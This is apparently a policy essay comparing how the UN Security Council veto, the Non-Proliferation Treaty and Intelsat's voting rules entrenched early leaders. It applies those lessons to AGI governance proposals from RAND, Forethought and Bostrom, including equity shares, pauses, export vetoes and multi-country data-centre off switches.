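The industry has partly split without such a policy. Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and the network says it spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Legislators who want stricter rules thus gain a wealthy ally but become partly dependent on money from a company they would regulate.

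Callander warns that early companies may also use their influence against later competitors by lobbying for standards that suit their own technology. Newcomers would then have a reason to copy the established approach, even if another might work better. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. But it would also require large developers to build widely accepted industry methods into their safety frameworks, and the companies that grew first will have had the most influence on those methods.

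## International bodies built around an early leader

States that are already ahead when an international body is founded can shape its rules and refuse to join unless the treaty protects their position. The founders of three such bodies gave the leading states special powers but identified those states in different ways. The UN Charter of 1945 names them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines them as states that had tested a nuclear weapon by a set date. The agreements behind Intelsat, a satellite network founded in 1964, identified them by telephone traffic.

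### Five names in the UN Charter

The Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, and every UN member promises to carry out its decisions. The UN Charter names five permanent members: the Republic of China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote, elects the Council's ten other members for two-year terms. Under Article 27, any decision that isn't procedural needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members.

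One permanent member of the UN Security Council can defeat a resolution that the other fourteen members support. In February 2022 eleven members voted for a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. The Council took no position and the war went on. The General Assembly condemned the invasion a few days later, but on such questions it can only make recommendations.

Article 108 gives the same five states a veto over changes to the Charter. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of all members (129 today), including every permanent member. A permanent member can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a general conference to review the Charter. No state can veto the call, but no such conference has ever met. Its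 proposals would need the same ratifications as any other amendment, so a permanent member could still block them. A US constitutional convention under Article V has a similar weakness, because the states must ratify its proposals.

UN members have enlarged the Security Council once. By 1963 the end of colonial rule had more than doubled the UN's original membership of 51, and the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Council's eleven. Of the permanent members, only the Republic of China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by August 1965. It did not affect their vetoes, and both sides in the Cold War wanted the new states' friendship. The change slightly reduced the five's influence, because even when they all agreed, they now needed the votes of four of the ten elected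 members to pass a resolution, up from two of the six.

No later proposal has succeeded. In 2005 three groups of states put forward rival plans.

| Plan | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Veto for the new permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Germany, India and Japan | 6 | 4 | Not for at least 15 years |
| African Union | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Italy, Pakistan and others | 0 | 10 | No new permanent members |

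None of the three plans came to a vote. Governments opened formal negotiations in 2009. In 2024 the members promised to enlarge the Council and give priority to Africa, but they did not agree on how many seats to add. In 2026 the Council still has fifteen members.

The veto is only part of the reason. The five permanent members have not had to block an enlargement since 1965, because no plan has won two-thirds of the Assembly. Pakistan opposes a permanent seat for India, Italy opposes one for Germany, and the 2005 plans reflect these rivalries. But the veto shapes the plans governments propose. Since any amendment needs the consent of all five, most reformers leave the existing vetoes alone and argue about who else should get a seat. African governments say they oppose the veto in principle but want new permanent members to have it as long as it exists. Their plan would raise the number of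 vetoes from five to eleven and, on Tsebelis's account of veto players, could only make agreement harder.

Governments have changed some UN practices without amending the Charter, but none of these changes lets the Security Council act over a permanent member's objection. The Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members, but the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. The Council doesn't count a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although Article 27 requires "concurring votes". Since 2022 the Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto.

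### A date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments signed the UN Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the five permanent members of the Security Council did not get their seats for having nuclear weapons. By the end of 1964, however, all five had tested one. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined.

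All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. In return, the treaty confirms their right to civil nuclear energy and promises them help with equipment and know-how. They were also promised cheap access to nuclear explosives for peaceful work such as digging canals, an idea that came to nothing. For many of them, the greatest benefit was probably that their neighbours gave up the bomb too. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, according to a note in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint from the American Society of International Law.

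Under Article VIII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an amendment needs a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. About thirty states without nuclear weapons therefore hold a veto too. An amendment would bind only the parties that ratified it, whereas an amendment to the UN Charter binds every UN member. The parties have never amended the treaty. When the main nuclear exporters wanted to trade with India, they exempted it from their own export rules in 2008 rather than change the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states.

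The Non-Proliferation Treaty once gave countries without nuclear weapons a way to put pressure on the nuclear powers. It took effect in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later to decide, by simple majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear powers had no veto, so the other parties could have chosen five-year renewals and made each one depend on progress towards disarmament. In May 1995 the conference instead extended the treaty indefinitely, in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments signed that ban, but it has never taken effect. Short renewals would have had their own dangers, since a country that expected the treaty to lapse might have started preparing to build a bomb.

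Most complaints since then concern Article VI, in which all parties promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The nuclear powers say they have made progress, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. They add that the article requires negotiation but sets no deadline for disarmament. Critics reply that all five are modernising their weapons and that China is building more. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice sided with the critics on the law, saying that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them.

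The reductions are large, but most followed deals between Washington and Moscow around the end of the Cold War, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026. It is hard to argue that the nuclear powers have kept the promise in full. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the other parties little means of enforcing that promise, since it set deadlines for their inspection agreements but none for disarmament. If the negotiations fail, the nuclear powers keep their weapons by default. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it binds none of them.

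### Votes for telephone traffic

In the early 1960s the United States had a long lead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which suggests a similar body for advanced AI, the Kennedy administration sought partners because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that AT&T, the largest American telephone company, would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. Congress therefore created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with foreign partners.

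The 1964 terms, printed in FCDO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes equal to its share of the investment. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Negotiators based these shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic, but also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. New members could take no more than 17% in total, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, so their entry could reduce the American share only to 50.6% (61 × 0.83).

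The United States could block anything, but it could not decide the most important matters alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States started with 61% of the votes, so these decisions needed 73.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For some decisions about the first satellites, the extra 12.5 points fell to 8.5 if members had not agreed after sixty days. On those decisions, the Europeans could delay but not stop a plan that the United States and those three allies supported. According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously anyway.

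The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. The agreement required a conference on permanent terms, and both sides expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973 and are set out in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | 1964 terms | 1973 terms |
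|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61.0% at first | Its share of use, up to 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points (8.5 for some after 60 days) | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Can the United States block alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager of the system | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |

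Each governor on the new board represented one large member or a group of smaller ones. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but a decision could still pass if all but three governors supported it, so the United States needed at least three other governors to block one. Members with little traffic had few votes on the board, but they also sat in an assembly where each state had one vote. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share of the board's votes fell to about a fifth by the late 1990s.

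### Would the leaders have joined without privileges?

Defenders of the Security Council veto say that the United Nations would not exist without it. The Charter could not take effect until all five permanent members had ratified it, so each could block the UN's creation. The US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations after the First World War, and it might also have rejected a body that could order sanctions or military action against American wishes. When smaller states attacked the veto in 1945, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the Charter to show them what they would be doing if they defeated the veto. The League had generally required unanimity, so the Charter took a veto away from most states.

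The argument is convincing for the United States and the Soviet Union, but less so for the others. France had only recently emerged from occupation. Britain pressed for France's seat, and the United States pressed for China's. Neither France nor China could have stopped the United Nations if the other three had not agreed to give them that power. Needing the leaders' consent also does not mean that every privilege they received was necessary to win it. A veto over military action may prevent a war between nuclear powers, which would do permanent damage, but a veto over adding a seat for India or Brazil prevents nothing comparable. Still, it is impossible to know whether the five would have accepted a narrower veto, because nobody made them choose.

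The defence is weaker for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it because it stopped other countries from getting the bomb. They would not have disarmed first, so the treaty probably had to let them keep their weapons, at least for a time. But France and China did not join until 1992, even though the treaty recognised them as nuclear-weapon states too, and it had operated for 22 years without them.

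Intelsat shows that a leader may accept privileges that shrink over time. Forethought suggests that the United States cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellites that could serve poor countries with simple ground stations, and was willing to give up later influence to control them. The United States also had less at stake than in the other two cases, because its armed forces had their own satellites and losing a vote at Intelsat could not draw it into a war.

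### Why Intelsat could adjust

The UN Charter names the Security Council's permanent members in Article 23, so growth alone cannot make Brazil one of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a device before 1967, so no others can now qualify. Intelsat, by contrast, regularly recalculated voting shares from each member's recent use of the satellites. If a member's share of traffic fell from 40% to 25%, it lost the power to keep the others below two-thirds of the votes, without anyone having to vote for the change.

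The 1973 terms also gave no single member a veto over amendments. An amendment approved by the assembly could take effect with the consent of two-thirds of the member states, provided they held two-thirds of the investment. If large investors refused, 85% of the states could bring it into force without them. An 85% rule for the UN Charter would let 165 of the 193 members overrule a permanent member.

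The United States accepted these rules even though it could have kept its majority by refusing. The 1964 terms stayed in force until they were replaced, and replacing them required the approval of members holding two-thirds of the old shares. But the United States had promised to negotiate, and its network depended on foreign governments to build or permit ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies. Other members could also build their own satellites. The 1973 agreement required them to consult Intelsat first, but Intelsat could respond only with recommendations. Regional networks and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. A government that dislikes the Security Council has no comparable alternative, because no other body can issue orders that bind every UN member.

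Tying votes to money does not keep voting shares current if members must vote to change them. The International Monetary Fund also gives richer members more votes, but revising their shares requires 85% of the total vote, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block a change alone. In 2010 the members agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. Intelsat avoided this problem because it could calculate each member's use from its bills. Military power, the usual justification for the permanent seats on the Security Council, is much harder to measure, and a formula that awarded votes for it would give governments another reason to arm.

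## What vetoes would protect for a leader in AI

Intelsat's members reduced the American vote as the American lead in satellites shrank, but a lead in AI might grow. A company or country with better AI than its rivals could earn more from it, spend the money on chips, data centres and power plants, and perhaps claim resources that nobody owns yet. If governments then let every party block changes to these holdings, any redistribution would need the leader's consent. The same rule adopted earlier would have protected a much smaller share, so the date of adoption matters as much as the rule. The need for consent follows from how vetoes work, but the lead's growth is a prediction and may be wrong.

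### Three parties and two dates

The numbers in this example are invented. Three parties, A, B and C, divide the income from AI, and somebody proposes to move 10 percentage points from A to the other two. The table shows what happens if they adopt a voting rule when the shares are 40/30/30, and if they adopt it after the shares have shifted to 90/5/5.

| Rule for changing the shares | Adopted at 40/30/30 | Adopted at 90/5/5 |
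|---|---|---|
| Two of the three parties must agree | Passes | Passes |
| More than half the votes, in proportion to shares | Passes, 60 to 40 | Fails, 10 to 90 |
| All three must agree | Fails, and A keeps 40 | Fails, and A keeps 90 |

Unanimity also protects B and C, because they can veto any attempt by A to take their last 10 points. If votes were proportional to shares, A could use its 90% to take those points. A weak party may therefore want a veto even though unanimity makes the gap permanent.

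The parties will also disagree about when to adopt unanimity. Suppose the shares are still 40/30/30, and everyone expects a race that will leave the winner with 90 and the others with 5 each. If A's chance of winning is *p*, its expected share is 90*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so on average A gains by waiting if *p* is above 41%. B and C each gain by waiting if their own chance is above 29%. Before rounding, these three thresholds add up to 100%, as do the parties' chances of winning. If the parties care only about their average share, at least one will therefore refuse to fix the shares now, unless every party's chance exactly equals its threshold.

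Agreement is easier if the race is wasteful. If the race destroys a tenth of the total, the limits rise to 46% for A and 33% for B and C, so parties with chances of 40%, 30% and 30% would all accept unanimity at the existing shares. They might also accept it because their fear of ending up with only 5 is stronger than their desire for 90, but A no longer has that fear once the race is over.

### How long an early lead lasts

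Technologies with many uses have usually spread. The pioneer's advantage fades as rivals copy it, hire its staff and invest. Some people expect AI to be different because it could help to build better AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study published by the research organisation RAND, models both possibilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it treats as AI that can replace human labour completely.

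The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Imitation narrows the gaps, but better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

The lead grows if the feedback between quality and use is strong enough to outweigh the forces that close the gaps. Suppose hardware is plentiful, and without this feedback the gaps in quality and use would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year. Let β be the effect of wider use on quality and ρ the effect of quality on use. The gaps grow if βρ is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lead therefore grows if both effects are 0.3, which gives a product of 0.09, but the follower catches up if both are 0.1, which gives 0.01.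 A lead can also grow without this feedback if AI research speeds itself up so much that a gap in quality widens on its own, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The table averages the results for fast and slow investment.

| Length of the head start | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
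|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

After twenty years, the leader in the middle group is only about 30% richer on average. With a 100-fold gap, by contrast, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

The percentages depend heavily on how often the simulation assumes an intelligence explosion, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and five-eighths of that range is above zero. About 2,500 of the runs therefore had an explosion built in, and 1,942 of these (roughly 78%) ended with a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise accepts the model,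 would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13% rather than 50%.

The top of the range is also a guess. It assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage after rivals have copied what they can. If copying removed nearly all of the advantage, the diffusion view would be right even with very rapid progress.

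The model compares whole economies, so it offers little evidence about a leading company, which its own government could tax. It also leaves out alliances and political reactions, and assumes the AI works safely. Sytsma warns that economic dominance need not be permanent or give the leader the power to coerce anyone.

The study's results on attempts to stop the leader give the argument about timing more support. Sytsma took the model runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and introduced strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware once its income was five times the follower's. These prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Introducing the restrictions earlier raised the second figure to only about 25%.

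### Who gets the stars

The largest unclaimed resources are in space. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that whoever first receives them might keep them for as long as civilisation lasts. He expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that space settlement could begin surprisingly soon. Sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Each craft could carry an AGI and robots to build industry on arrival.

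His argument then depends on whether a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer. If it is, and no later invention changes this, nobody can take a system from its first owner by force. Owners may still sell systems or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would keep that power. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A deliberate allocation might be fairer, but any mistake in it would also last.

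Every step of this argument is speculative. MacAskill notes that on Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them. He answers that people may eventually invent everything that can be invented, after which no new weapon would upset the balance.

Vetoes matter before the spacecraft leave, while governments can still decide who may send them and what the senders may keep. Once owners can hold a star system by force, they don't need a veto. If a leader is ready to launch and an agreement to share the stars needs its consent, the leader can refuse and wait, because without an agreement, whoever reaches a star system first keeps it.

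### Selling shares in the leader

Proposals for governing AGI also start from different baselines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from existing ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Under his plan, one or more companies would develop AGI, much as they do now, but people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, could still regulate the companies, tax their profits and stop dangerous products. But it would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise them, tax away their gains or force foreign shareholders to sell.

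Letting people buy shares does not redistribute wealth as giving them shares would. A pension fund that buys 1% of a company at the market price pays what 1% is thought to be worth, and profits only if the company does better than expected. People with no savings cannot buy any. Bostrom accepts that poor countries would have very little influence per person, but notes that they might have none under an American government project. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

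He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. It would be 0.96 for a project that Americans owned equally and nobody else owned. The comparison probably makes his plan look more equal than it would be, since founders and early investors own a far larger part of the leading AI companies than of the world's stock markets.

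Control could be even more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares in the top class and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread too. But founders with such a majority could block a later change to the voting rules.

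Critics also object that the plan would reward people who founded or funded AI companies, even though their work may have made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom has replied that people who invested under the existing rules should be able to rely on them, and that moral blame may be a better response than taking their money. He would accept higher taxes on enormous gains, as long as the rates stayed well below 100%. His reply resembles Cohen's case for respecting property that people have planned around, but it is weaker for gains a thousand times larger than anyone planned for.

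The promise not to expropriate would give shareholders something close to a veto over redistribution beyond ordinary taxes. Governments would make that promise before they knew how much wealth it covered. They might break it, so Bostrom wants data centres in several countries and influential investors who would resist a seizure. He thinks property law has been tested more thoroughly than any new international body, and that his plan could start at once because present arrangements are already close enough to it.

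### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill would give governments control instead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire companies to build AGI and agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Votes would be proportional to equity, which the draft divides as follows.

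| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals who buy in | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, when to release a model and whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other holders have at most 48%, so they could not make these major decisions without American consent.

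The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States much either. Companies and individuals would get equity but no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only the remaining equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to take major decisions alone too. The proposal's summary would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but its draft treaty omits that requirement.

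MacAskill acknowledges these drawbacks. He calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, and says the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". But he argues that the United States would refuse anything much less favourable, and that the likely alternative is American control with no partners. He also worries that the project would be slow and bureaucratic, and that putting AGI development in one place could concentrate power. Bostrom objects that treaties protect investors less reliably than property law, and that an Intelsat for AGI would not by itself stop rival projects.

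The plan's baseline is the present balance of power, and it gives the United States a majority of the equity to reflect its lead. The terms would be temporary, like those of the original Intelsat. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Forethought's draft does not specify what happens if they fail to agree. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing every alternative. It gave up its majority in the original Intelsat partly because it still needed its partners, and five years after AGI it might need them much less.

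MacAskill has also proposed an AGI convention with a temporary constitution. The expiry date keeps the first bargain from being final, but it raises the same problem as any sunset clause. If the constitution lapsed and left no rules, a leader who could manage without rules would have more bargaining power in talks about the next one. The others would be better off with a default that the leader also disliked, such as a large cut in its voting share until everyone agreed on new terms.

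A temporary advantage can also help create a lasting one. In Forethought's example, leaders who are sure of ten years in power use them to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty. MacAskill thinks AGI systems could even enforce a constitution indefinitely, in which case nobody could undo it by amendment, reinterpretation or neglect.

### Whom a pause would favour

Some of the 2026 proposals would slow the most advanced AI work. One bill on Crowell & Moring's list for the new Congress would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. MacAskill wants his international project to have a big enough lead to stop for a few months at a time to deal with dangers. People disagree about whether such pauses would protect the leader or let its rivals catch up, often because they have different kinds of pause in mind.

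Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI scores 8 on a scale of ability and the follower's scores 6. Each normally gains a point a month, and the pause lasts four months.

| What the pause forbids | Leader after four months | Follower after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 |
| Progress by the leader | 8 | 10 |
| Progress by anyone | 8 | 6 |
| Going above 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Progress by anyone except the leader | 12 | 6 |

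Bostrom's warning about rivals and MacAskill's remark about entrenching American dominance can both be right. Bostrom's warning fits the second row, because a developer that stops for safety work while others are close behind may lose the race to someone less careful. MacAskill's remark fits the last row, because members of his project would stop training advanced models elsewhere while the project itself continued.

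If the bill in Congress stopped all American developers, it would preserve their ranking, as in the third row. But it would not bind developers in China, who could catch up with the American leader, as in the second row.

A ceiling is better for followers than a complete freeze. Forethought's draft treaty would set one at 10²⁷ computational operations for training a model, so countries could keep improving their AI below that level. It would also let the project approve training above the ceiling. Followers could then reach the ceiling but not pass it, and they would catch up with the leader only if the project observed the ceiling too.

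None of these pauses stops a company from selling what it has already built. During a complete freeze, the leader could sell its better product, spend the income on chips and resume training with more computing power than before. Sytsma's hardware loop works in a similar way. A pause meant to keep the gap between rivals constant would therefore have to cover hardware as well as training, which would make the pause harder to agree on and to check.

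The rule for ending a pause matters as much as the rule for starting it. If development resumes on a set date unless everyone agrees to extend the pause, whoever is most eager to resume can end it. If the pause lasts until everyone agrees to lift it, whoever gains most from it can prolong it. That might be a leader with a profitable product that rivals aren't allowed to overtake, or a country that thinks more powerful AI is too dangerous to build. The country has a good case for a veto, since a mistake with such a system could be impossible to undo.

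### Where the leader needs permission

Other parties' vetoes can restrain a leader if it needs their permission to grow. This is the best reply to the argument about timing, because the need for permission makes no expansion the default outcome. Suppose new data centres would bring the leader 60 units of income, but it needs machines that only one supplier makes. If neither has another option and they split the gain equally, as in the wage example, each gets 30. If the leader already has the machines, it gets all 60.

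Today the physical parts of AI development need far more permission than the software does.

| Act | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| Training or releasing a model in the United States | No general federal licence |
| Launching a public chatbot in China | Registration with the authorities |
| Building a data centre | Usually local planning consent, environmental permits and a grid connection |
| Exporting the most advanced AI chips from the United States to China | A US export licence |
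| Buying a large rival in the United States | Notice and a waiting period, after which the government must go to court to stop the deal |
| Launching a rocket from the United States | A federal licence |

Foreign governments hold some of the most useful vetoes. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government controls their export. Forethought suggests countries like the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could threaten to withhold equipment unless the United States agreed to share control of AGI. MacAskill admits such threats seem unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

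Permissions restrain the leader less if its own government issues them and wants it to win. In Bostrom's version with a single AGI company, governments would offer the company subsidies and regulatory waivers and let it buy its competitors. MacAskill also thinks governments could speed up his project by waiving planning and environmental rules. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming planets or stars as territory, but any country may withdraw with a year's notice.

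The power to refuse a building permit also loses its force once the building is finished. A town that could have refused a data centre can't easily close it ten years later. A chip supplier keeps its influence until the leader can make its own chips, because the leader has to keep buying as chips wear out and better ones appear.

Both philosophers therefore want vetoes that continue after AGI exists. MacAskill would split the encrypted files that make up a model among the founding members, so that nobody could run the model unless two-thirds of the members agreed. The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to off switches in the data centres. Bostrom suggests data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. For example, nine countries might each hold a key, with messages from at least four needed to keep the machines running. It would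 then take at least six countries to shut the machines down by sending nothing. Because the machines would stop by default, a deadlock would no longer favour the leader.

The host country would have to accept these controls while it still needed something from the others, and it might later find a way to remove them. Other countries could also use the controls to stop a useful system over an unrelated quarrel. For example, six governments in a trade dispute with the United States could halt hospitals' AI services along with everything else. Bostrom would therefore limit the power to cases where a country's contractual rights are at stake. Someone would then have to decide whether those rights were at stake, and a country that disagreed with the decision could still withhold its message.
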